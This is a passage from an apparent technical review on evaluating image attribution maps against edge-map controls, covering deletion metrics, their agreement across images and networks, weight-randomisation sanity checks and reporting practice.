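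The centre map's score also depends on the size of the edit, because a large edit almost always includes the centre. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the centre map scored 0.290 and the best method, a combination of three maps, scored 0.336. On the eight with the largest edits, the centre map scored higher, with 0.925 against 0.743. The editing tools also changed pixels outside the region they were asked to edit. In the typical photograph, 17.5% of the changed area was outside that region, and for one of the tools the figure was 34.5%. Some maps may therefore lose points for marking pixels that the tools did change.

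### Controls for other kinds of data

Edge maps apply only to images, but other data have equivalents. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) explains forecasts from a network that models the Earth system, using Hurricane Laura as an example. Its controls are a random ranking of the inputs and a ranking by the size of their values, which corresponds to using the raw image as a map. A forecast has no class score, so the deletion test measures how far the prediction moves in either direction, in standard deviations of the forecast quantity.

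Removing inputs in the order given by Integrated Gradients changed the prediction more than either control did. Ranking inputs by size is the right control for Integrated Gradients, so this result indicates that the gradients improve the ranking, at least for this one storm.

For CT scans, *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026) uses a bell curve centred on the middle slice as its control. The networks learn only whether a whole scan shows a disease, and their attention weights are supposed to indicate which slices show it. The bell curve ignores the images, but it located the diseased slices better than existing attention methods did on head, chest and abdominal scans. On chest scans its AUROC was 0.78, and no existing method exceeded 0.69. The paper's training method beat the bell curve by at least 0.019 on head scans, 0.08 on chest scans and 0.06 on abdominal scans. These scores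 measure localisation, so they don't show that the network's diagnosis depends on the diseased slices.

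## How far the metrics agree with each other and across images

Comparing an explanation method with an edge map is only worthwhile if the metric gives consistent results. Tomsett and colleagues used methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, to check whether a metric ranks maps in the same order on every image, whether MoRF and LeRF agree, and whether different metrics agree. A metric must pass these checks to be accurate, but passing them doesn't prove that it measures the right thing.

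Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement among any number of rankings, here one per image:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random rankings. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

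With many images and no ties, alpha is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images. If a metric compares two maps and the first wins on 80% of images, two randomly chosen images give the same ranking with probability 0.68 and opposite rankings with probability 0.32, so alpha is 0.36. For alpha to reach 0.65, the first map would have to win on about 90% of images.

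### One network and 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and computed maps for all 10,000 test images. They compared a Sobel map with four explanation methods: gradient magnitude, Gradient-Input, SHAP (which estimates each pixel's average contribution across combinations of other pixels) and deep Taylor decomposition (which passes the output back through the layers as positive relevance). They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels by replacing them with either the dataset mean or random colours. They also tested a single-pixel metric, which removes one pixel at a time from the intact image and correlates the drops in output with the map's values.

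The table gives alpha for each metric, with 100 pixels removed for MoRF and LeRF.

| Metric | Mean fill, with Sobel | Mean fill, without Sobel | Random fill, with Sobel | Random fill, without Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LeRF | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Even the highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it was calculated with the Sobel map included. MoRF ranked that map low more consistently than it ranked the explanation methods, and a control like this can raise alpha a lot. For example, if a metric always puts the control last but orders two explanation methods at random, alpha is 0.75 with the control and 0 without it. The values without Sobel are therefore the better guide for choosing between explanation methods.

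A low alpha means that the average ranking is a poor guide to which map is best for a particular photograph. The average scores themselves were precise, with very narrow confidence intervals from 10,000 images. A noisy metric could lower alpha, but one method may also really work better on some images and another on others. Alpha clearly depends on the fill too, since switching from the mean to random colours cut it from 0.37 to 0.13 for MoRF, with the same network and maps.

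### Where the Sobel map placed

The Sobel map ranked low under MoRF and last on the single-pixel metric, but under LeRF it and deep Taylor decomposition had the best scores with both fills. Gradient-Input came last under LeRF, although it came first under MoRF with mean fill.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for this reversal. Edge-like maps assign low relevance to large areas of even colour, and overwriting those areas removes little that helps identify the object. Under MoRF, replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves a visible line. The Sobel map's success under LeRF therefore doesn't require ROAD's fill, though that fill may add to it.

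Negative attribution values are the other reason. Gradient-Input and SHAP did worse than random under LeRF, which first removes the pixels that supposedly count most against the class. Removing them should raise the class probability, but it was already above 0.99 for 59% of the images and could barely rise further. On the 1,600 images where the probability was at most 0.8, both methods beat random.

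Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the MoRF and LeRF scores across images for each method, and found correlations from 0.11 for Sobel to 0.77 for SHAP. A high AOPC is good under MoRF but bad under LeRF, so if maps that did well under one order also did well under the other, the correlation should be negative. The correlations are probably positive because the model's output falls quickly for some images, whichever pixels are removed first.

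### Attempts to raise agreement across images

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise alpha by training the network with masked images, adversarial perturbations, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. They tested twelve explanation methods with eight metrics on five datasets.

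Averaged over metrics and datasets, masked images raised alpha by 0.06 and all three changes together raised it by 0.08. Adversarial perturbations alone lowered it slightly. The effects varied widely around these averages. On photographs of cars, masked images with focal loss lowered alpha for Average Drop from 0.61 to 0.50, but raised it from 0.07 to 0.36 for a reversed version of that metric, which hides the highlighted regions instead of the others.

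When the ranking of methods varies less from image to image, a comparison needs fewer images. In a deletion test of four methods on bird photographs, RISE came first on about 60% of images when the network was trained in the ordinary way, and on more than 80% when it was trained with masked images and focal loss. But the second kind of training lowered the network's accuracy on the birds from 76.6% to 73.9%. The maps also explain the newly trained network, so the results don't help someone compare maps for a network already in use.

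Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, got higher alpha values from a test that removes no pixels. They arranged four photographs in a grid, two of them from the class being explained, and measured how much of the map's importance fell on those two. On ImageNet, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 for their metrics. An edge map should do badly on this test because it doesn't depend on the class being explained.

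However, different versions of the metric ranked the explanation methods differently. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a map that marks a single pixel in a correct photograph would get a perfect score, so a metric can be consistent and still give a useless map a high score.

### Agreement across networks and datasets

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, asked whether a ranking of explanation methods from one network or dataset holds for another. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, compares eight methods on 26 combinations of network, dataset and removal order. It includes six convolutional networks and four datasets (food, scenes, ImageNet and satellite images). They call a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong.

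| What differed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| MoRF or LeRF | 0 of 9 |

The ranking was much more stable during training than between networks. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the rankings after 100 and 150 passes through the training data were almost the same as after 200. This makes it less likely that the disagreement between networks is just noise in the scores.

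An explanation method may suit one network better than another, so disagreement between networks doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed. That can't explain the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF, which Duan and colleagues compared on the same networks and datasets. In a smaller test with four combinations, ROAD, which Rong and colleagues designed to reduce conflicts between rankings, produced no strong correlation.

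To combine the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues take the share $P$ of combinations in which one method beats another and compute $\log(P/(1-P))$. They then score the methods so that the differences between scores fit these values. Gradient-Input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07, a gap that corresponds to Gradient-Input winning only about 56% of the time. Deconvolution came last by a wide margin, with −3.97.

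Duan and colleagues expect a wide range of test cases to balance out missingness bias. A wide range can balance out errors that vary from case to case, but not an error that favours the same kind of map in every case. The benchmark also has no control map, so it doesn't show whether the top-ranked method would beat an edge map.

Metrics developed for ordinary photographs may not suit satellite images, so Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten metrics on three remote-sensing datasets.

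### Symmetric Relevance Gain

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) traced much of the disagreement to the fill. They ranked explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four segment sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. MoRF produced 17 different rankings and LeRF produced 23.

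Their explanation starts from $R$, the area under the curve for a random removal order. Filling the removed pixels with realistic content from a diffusion model keeps $R$ high, while pasting in pieces of another photograph makes the output fall quickly, so $R$ is low. Under MoRF, no map can beat random by more than $R$, because a probability can't fall below zero. Under LeRF, the limit is $1-R$. If $R$ is 0.2, a map can beat random by at most 0.2 under MoRF and 0.8 under LeRF.

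A fill with a low $R$ therefore narrows the spread between methods under MoRF, and one with a high $R$ narrows it under LeRF. The experiments followed this pattern, as the spread correlated with $R$ at 0.88 under MoRF and −0.92 under LeRF.

Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) adds the two leads over random. With $A$ for the area under a map's curve, $R$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - A_{\mathrm{MoRF}}) + (A_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - R) = A_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - A_{\mathrm{MoRF}}$$

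This is the combined score described earlier, without the division by two. It reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring, low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the standard deviation of the score across set-ups fell from about 0.11 under either order to 0.02.

Blücher and colleagues give 1 as the best possible SRG regardless of the fill, but for most classifiers no map can reach it. For the additive five-pixel classifier, the correct map scores only 0.417.

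SRG removes effects that shift both curves by the same amount, but not those that favour particular maps. This may be why Picard and colleagues still found that rankings changed with the fill. An edge map's advantage under LeRF would cancel only if the map did equally badly under MoRF.

### Deleting one patch at a time

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) avoid heavily damaged images by dividing each image into 16 patches and deleting only one at a time. They record how far each deletion lowers the class score, add up the map's values within each patch, and compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the drops. Suppose four patches cause drops of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the map's sums for them are 5, 2, 3 and 0. The sums rank the middle two patches in the opposite order, so the correlation is 0.8.

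Before the test, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune the network on a training set in which half of the images have one random patch missing. The test images then resemble the training images, and the random choice of patch prevents mask leakage. They call the resulting metric the in-domain single-deletion score.

The ranking of the methods changed very little with the type of fill or the number of patches. The ranking with zero fill had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for random fill and 0.96 with the one for blur. Rankings with 4 and 64 patches had correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 with the 16-patch ranking, although most methods scored close to zero with 64 patches. With 16 patches, the best general-purpose method on a ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients, scored only 0.25.

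The test never deletes two patches together, so it can't detect redundancy, such as when a classifier needs only one of a cat's ears. It also defines importance as the drop from deleting a single patch, which is what occlusion measures, so an occlusion map computed on the same network with the same patches and fill would score a perfect 1. Hesse and colleagues accept that considering only single patches is a simplification, and argue that any explanation simpler than the network has to simplify somewhere.

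In their comparison, ordinary deletion favoured maps of absolute values, while the single-deletion score favoured signed maps for the better methods. When they recomputed the map after each step of ordinary deletion, signed versions of Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients scored better there too. Some of the disagreement between the metrics therefore probably arises because ordinary deletion keeps using a map of the intact image after much of that image has been removed.

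### Whether the metrics need to agree

MoRF and LeRF may disagree because they measure different qualities of a map. A doctor checking whether a diagnosis rests on the right tissue needs a map that does well under MoRF. To crop images without changing the classifier's answers, an engineer needs one that does well under LeRF. Hesse and colleagues regard each test as a slightly different proxy for quality and recommend using several.

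This is a good reason not to require perfect agreement, but it doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The 17 rankings that Blücher and colleagues obtained under MoRF all used the same removal order, so differences in what MoRF and LeRF measure can't explain why those rankings differ.

Removing segments instead of pixels can change a method from one of the best to one of the worst. Gradient-Input leads the Meta-Rank table, which is based on removing pixels, but its SRG was only 0.05 when Blücher and colleagues removed segments, with each image divided into 25. A random map gets 0, and Integrated Gradients got 0.23. Gradient-Input scored low partly because its positive and negative values cancel when averaged over a large segment. Using absolute values raised its score to 0.19.

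### Faithfulness scores and usefulness to people

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps help people understand a classifier. The 1,150 participants first studied images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps. The usefulness score divides a group's accuracy by that of a group that never saw maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

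In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
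| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Colin and colleagues report that none of the faithfulness metrics predicted whether or when a method would help. Measures of how complex a map looks, or of how hard it is to tell what feature it points to, predicted failures better. With only a handful of methods and three tasks, the study could have missed a moderate link between faithfulness and usefulness, but it should have detected a strong one.

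A weak link between faithfulness and usefulness is plausible because an accurate map helps only if a person can understand it. A full list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to most people. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024), who worked on the same experiments, suggests that attribution maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. That may be enough to reveal that a classifier uses snow to recognise huskies, but not to explain its mistakes on ImageNet. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that researchers often confuse faithfulness with usefulness, and recommends evaluating them separately.

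The control in these experiments marks visually striking regions without using the classifier, much as an edge map does. Every explanation method beat it on the first two tasks. On ImageNet, the control scored slightly higher than SmoothGrad, occlusion and Grad-CAM. With about 30 participants per group, though, differences that small could be due to chance.

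## What it means when an edge map ties with an explanation method

Suppose Integrated Gradients and a Sobel map get the same deletion score on a few hundred photographs. The tie has at least five possible interpretations, and several can be true at once, so it does not by itself show that Integrated Gradients explains nothing about the classifier.

| Reading | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
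| The sample is too small | Compute a paired interval | The interval is wide |
| The test can't tell good maps from bad | Score a map known to be good, or change the fill | The good map ties too |
| The evidence is redundant | Remove each part alone, then show each part alone | Removing one part does little, but many parts suffice alone |
| The method mostly redraws the image | Randomise the classifier's weights | The map hardly changes |
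| The classifier relies on outlines | Plant a cue away from strong edges | The method finds the cue and the edge map misses it |

### Whether the scores are really tied

Suppose a researcher compares the two maps image by image, and the method's lead averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With $n$ images, the 95% interval is

$$0.01 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If an explanation method leads the edge map by an average of 0.01 on 200 images, the confidence interval for that lead runs from about −0.004 to 0.024, so the method may or may not be better. The same lead on 2,000 images gives an interval from 0.006 to 0.014, and the method is clearly ahead. The interval first excludes zero at 385 images, but if the true lead is 0.01, a study of that size has only a 50% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 785 images.

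Pairing the scores by image makes the interval much narrower. Suppose each map's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, mostly because some photographs are easier than others. If a researcher scored the two maps on separate sets of 200 images, the interval would run from −0.039 to 0.059.

An interval that includes zero doesn't establish a tie. To claim one, a researcher has to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.02, the study of 2,000 images establishes a tie, but the study of 200 doesn't. The larger study also shows that the method is better, though by less than the margin.

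### Whether the test could have separated them

More images narrow the interval but don't remove a bias in the test. If a good map would also have tied with the edge map, the tie is no evidence against the method. Researchers rarely have a map they know is good, but some networks supply one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces HiT, a transformer that keeps the information from different patches largely separate. Its class score is the sum of one contribution per patch, and these contributions form a map. The paper compares this map with Grad-CAM and attention rollout on the same network. The table gives some of the insertion areas, where higher is better.

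| Photographs | Fill | HiT's own map | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Zeros | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | Blur | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Pets | Zeros | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Pets | Blur | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

On pets with blur, the test didn't distinguish HiT's own map from Grad-CAM, so an edge map also scoring 0.60 there would not have been a reason to reject Grad-CAM.

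HiT's map is an imperfect answer key. The contributions add up to the class score, but the weight of each patch depends on the others, so removing one patch changes the contributions of the rest. HiT is also less accurate than a comparable standard transformer (75.0% against 81.1% on ImageNet), and a test that works on HiT may not work on a ResNet.

For an ordinary network, a researcher can instead add noise to a map to make it worse, as Zheng and colleagues did. If the map's score doesn't get worse, the test is not sensitive enough for a researcher to interpret a tie. Another easy check is to replace ROAD's linear fill with mean colour. If the method then scores better than the edge map, the linear fill's bias towards edges may have produced the tie.

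### Redundant evidence

Suppose an image has 20 patches, ten of which contain a cue, and the classifier outputs 1 whenever at least one cue is visible. A perfect map ranks those ten patches first, but the output stays at 1 until the tenth is removed. If the test stops after six patches, every map gets the same score, including a random one. If removal continues, the perfect map brings the output to zero after ten patches, while a random order takes about 19 on average. Insertion barely separates the two, because the perfect map needs one patch to bring the output to 1 and a random order needs about two on average.

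To check for redundancy, a researcher can measure how far the output falls when one patch disappears from the intact image, and how far it rises when the same patch appears alone on an empty one. In an additive classifier these are equal:

$$f(\text{all}) - f(\text{all but } i) = f(\text{only } i) - f(\text{none})$$

In the example, the fall is 0 for every patch, but the rise is 1 for ten of them. That pattern is good evidence of redundancy. Its absence is weaker evidence against redundancy, because a single patch on an empty canvas does not look like a photograph, so the classifier may miss a cue it would normally use.

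Redundancy can also make it unclear which map is correct. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem about Shapley values, the average contributions that SHAP estimates. When two features are perfectly correlated, a feature's Shapley value can differ by an arbitrary factor depending on what "absent" means. One definition replaces the absent feature with a reference value, and the other infers it from the remaining features. Two very different maps could then both be correct, each under its own definition of "absent".

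### Randomising the weights

A method that mostly redraws the image will tend to tie with an edge map because it is nearly an edge detector itself. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this directly by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, recomputing the map for the same image and checking whether it changed. In one version they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down, until no learned weights were left. In another they randomised each layer on its own. They compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, and by two measures of visual similarity. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

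Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights changed. Maps from Guided Backprop and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, hardly changed. For one skeletal X-ray, the Guided Backprop maps of a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Backprop and its variants produced the maps that most resembled the edge detector's output. When Adebayo and colleagues set everything except the edges in an image to zero, the maps from these methods still looked much the same.

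The results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient-Input depend on whether the correlation keeps the signs of the values. After the top layers were randomized, the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero, but the correlation of the absolute values stayed high and the outline of the bird remained visible. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still shows its subject, especially if the background is zero. The check should therefore use the same values as the removal test. If that test sorts pixels by magnitude, a low signed correlation doesn't show that the pixel ranking depends on what the model learned.

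### Why Guided Backprop recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the Guided Backprop result mathematically. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer of random filters. Take a small patch $y$ of the image. A filter $w$ responds only if $w \cdot y > 0$, and the backward pass uses only the filters that responded. Random filters point in every direction, but those that respond all lean towards $y$. On average their sideways parts cancel:

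$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the filter responds and 0 if it doesn't. The average is the patch scaled to a fixed length.

The plain gradient multiplies each filter by a later weight that is negative as often as positive, so the weighted filters cancel and leave noise. Guided Backprop sets the negative weights to zero, so the weighted filters add up. Across all patches, they approximately rebuild the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

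This works because the patches are small. For 3-by-3 colour patches, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, the patch is the whole image, and even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters.

Training changes the result somewhat. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, so flat patches drop out, and later layers filter out more. This leaves a partial copy of the image that keeps many of its outlines. Nie and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that the network VGG-16 classified it as a "busby". The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backprop map stayed almost the same, even though the answer it was meant to explain had changed.

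Guided Backprop's maps also looked very similar to the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the value of its left neighbour, except that Guided Backprop left out some of the background. It therefore depends on the learned weights to some extent. In an untrained VGG-16 it reproduced fine detail that it omitted in the trained one, so calling it "invariant to the weights" is a slight exaggeration, at least for that network.

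### Objections to the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can distort the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map of the trained network marks the digit, and a map of an untrained network may well mark it too. The two maps would then match even if the method works.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one, each picture contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After fine-tuning, both the gradient and Guided Backprop marked only the espresso, whereas without it they marked both objects, as an edge map would.

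This is a good reason not to dismiss Guided Backprop as a pure edge detector, but it doesn't contradict the theory. A network that learns to ignore baboons can learn filters that block baboon patches, and Guided Backprop would then redraw only the espresso. The experiment shows that the method can find the relevant object, but not that it can find the parts of it that mattered. Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps and don't measure how often this works.

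Another objection is that noise improves a method's result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that SSIM, one of the visual similarity measures, is close to zero for two unrelated noise patterns. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which partly explains why gradient maps do so well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights may itself add noise to the gradients, and notes that the outcome depends on how the random weights are drawn.

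Binder and colleagues also point out that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. Suppose the last intact layer has a group of strong activations and an equally large group that are a tenth as strong. If the strong group raises the input of a randomly weighted unit above, the probability that the weak group raises it even more is only

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi} \approx 0.03$$

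When a layer is randomised, the regions that produced strong activations usually still dominate the output, so a faithful map should still mark them. In ResNets, skip connections also carry activations around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly related to the original ones.

They developed these arguments to explain why the weight-randomisation test disagreed with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the removal test, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked squares of each photograph with blurred copies. Guided Backprop beat the gradient, Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although all three beat it on the weight test. They conclude that the weight test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

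That conclusion is sound, but the removal result doesn't restore confidence in Guided Backprop, because the comparison included no edge map. Blurring changes a square most where it contains outlines or fine texture, so a Sobel map might have done just as well.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes. Smooth MPRT reduces noise by averaging the maps of several slightly altered copies of the image. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map's entropy, a measure of its complexity, rises when the whole network is randomized. An edge map's entropy doesn't change, so it correctly fails. But Guided Backprop might pass for the wrong reason, because its map would also become more complex if it redrew only part of the image for a trained network and all of it for a random one.

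Correlating the method's map with the Sobel map before and after randomisation also helps to interpret a tie. If the correlation is high both times, the similarity probably comes from the image or the network's architecture, not from anything the network learned.

### When the classifier relies on outlines

An attribution map that looks like an edge map can be correct. Take a one-row image with pixel values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. For each inner pixel, a small network subtracts the left neighbour from the right one, subtracts another 0.1 and sets negative results to zero. It then adds up the results, which gives a score of 1. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is 0, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 0. It marks only the four pixels around the step, which is correct because small changes to the two outermost pixels don't affect the score.

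Adebayo and colleagues analysed a similar network with a single 3-by-3 filter and showed that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes near an edge, so convolution alone can produce edge-like maps.

A planted cue can show whether a method follows the classifier when the classifier relies on something other than outlines. Sarpong and Commey describe this kind of test for text, in which the tester inserts a known shortcut, verifies that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the map ranks it near the top. For images, the cue must not create an edge. For example, a patch of sky could brighten by 0.1 over 30 pixels, which gives a Sobel magnitude of about 0.03, compared with 4 for a straight step from black to white.

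The researcher would add this glow to most photographs of one class and few of the other, train a classifier on them, and confirm that adding or removing the glow changes the classifier's output. If the explanation method marks the glow, it can highlight areas without edges when the classifier relies on them. Where it agrees with the edge map on ordinary photographs, it is then more likely to be showing what the classifier uses. If the method misses the glow, it was probably tracing the image's edges in both cases, regardless of what the classifier used.

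The cue test needs a second network, trained with the glow equally common in both classes. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, the maps highlighted the watermark almost regardless of whether it had been a cue in training, so testing only one network could have given a misleading result. The cue test doesn't prove that the original classifier relies on outlines. A researcher could check this by blurring a narrow band along the outlines and comparing the drop in output with the drop from blurring an equal area elsewhere.

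### Beating the edge map is not proof of faithfulness

An explanation method can also beat the edge map because its designers optimised it for the test. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce attribution maps. Part of the training rewards maps whose summed values over a group of patches correlate with the change in output when that group is removed. The network also learns to imitate maps from existing methods, but only maps that score well enough on all of ten faithfulness metrics, including deletion and insertion. Across 12 tasks, DeepFaith had the best overall faithfulness on ten metrics.

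DeepFaith's maps can still be faithful, since its training uses real changes in the classifier's output. But a high score mainly confirms that the training worked, as with Møller and colleagues' Ra-NEM. Once trained, DeepFaith computes maps without running the classifier, so randomising the classifier's weights at that point wouldn't change them, just as it wouldn't change an edge map. A fair weight test would have to retrain DeepFaith on the randomised classifier.

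Guo and colleagues prove that a map with the best possible correlation for every collection of groups is also optimal on the deletion-style metrics. The proof assumes that such a map exists, but sometimes none does. Suppose removing part A lowers the output by 0.4, removing B or C alone does nothing, removing A and B together lowers it by 0.4, and removing B and C together lowers it by 1. A needs a higher value than C because removing A alone lowers the output more than removing C alone. But C also needs a higher value than A, because removing B and C together lowers the output more than removing A and B together. These requirements conflict, so no map can have the best possible correlation for every collection of groups.

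Optimising an explanation method for its deletion score can also exploit the fill that replaces removed pixels. Jain and colleagues found that black patches can make a ResNet misclassify images as crossword puzzles. A trained explainer could learn to place the holes where they cause such mistakes. This would improve its deletion score without identifying any evidence for the original class. The edge map can't adapt, so it would score worse. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a researcher chooses the SmoothGrad noise level that gives the best deletion score. Testing the final method on new images with a different fill reduces the risk.

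### What a report of the comparison should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. It covers the output being explained, the unit of attribution (such as pixels or segments), the reference image, the treatment of absent features and the random seeds. They also recommend at least one randomisation check, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, which measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. They consider the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient.

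A report that compares an explanation method with an edge map should give the edge map's formula and resolution, and say whether the researchers smoothed all maps equally and how the program broke ties between pixels. For the removal test, it should give the fill, the order, the step size and the point where removal stopped, along with the scores of a random map and of a good or deliberately damaged map. It should also say whether anyone tuned the method on the same metric, images or fill.

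A report should give the average paired difference with its interval and the margin for calling a tie. Here is an example with invented numbers: "On 2,000 photographs, Integrated Gradients beat the Sobel map by 0.010 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.014, margin 0.02) and scored higher on 54% of images. Adding noise to half of its map lowered its score by 0.05. After weight randomisation, the map's absolute values still had a rank correlation of 0.6 with those of the original map." These results would show that the test could detect a damaged map, that the lead over the edge map was real but within the margin for a tie, and that much of the map's pattern didn't depend on what the network had learned.
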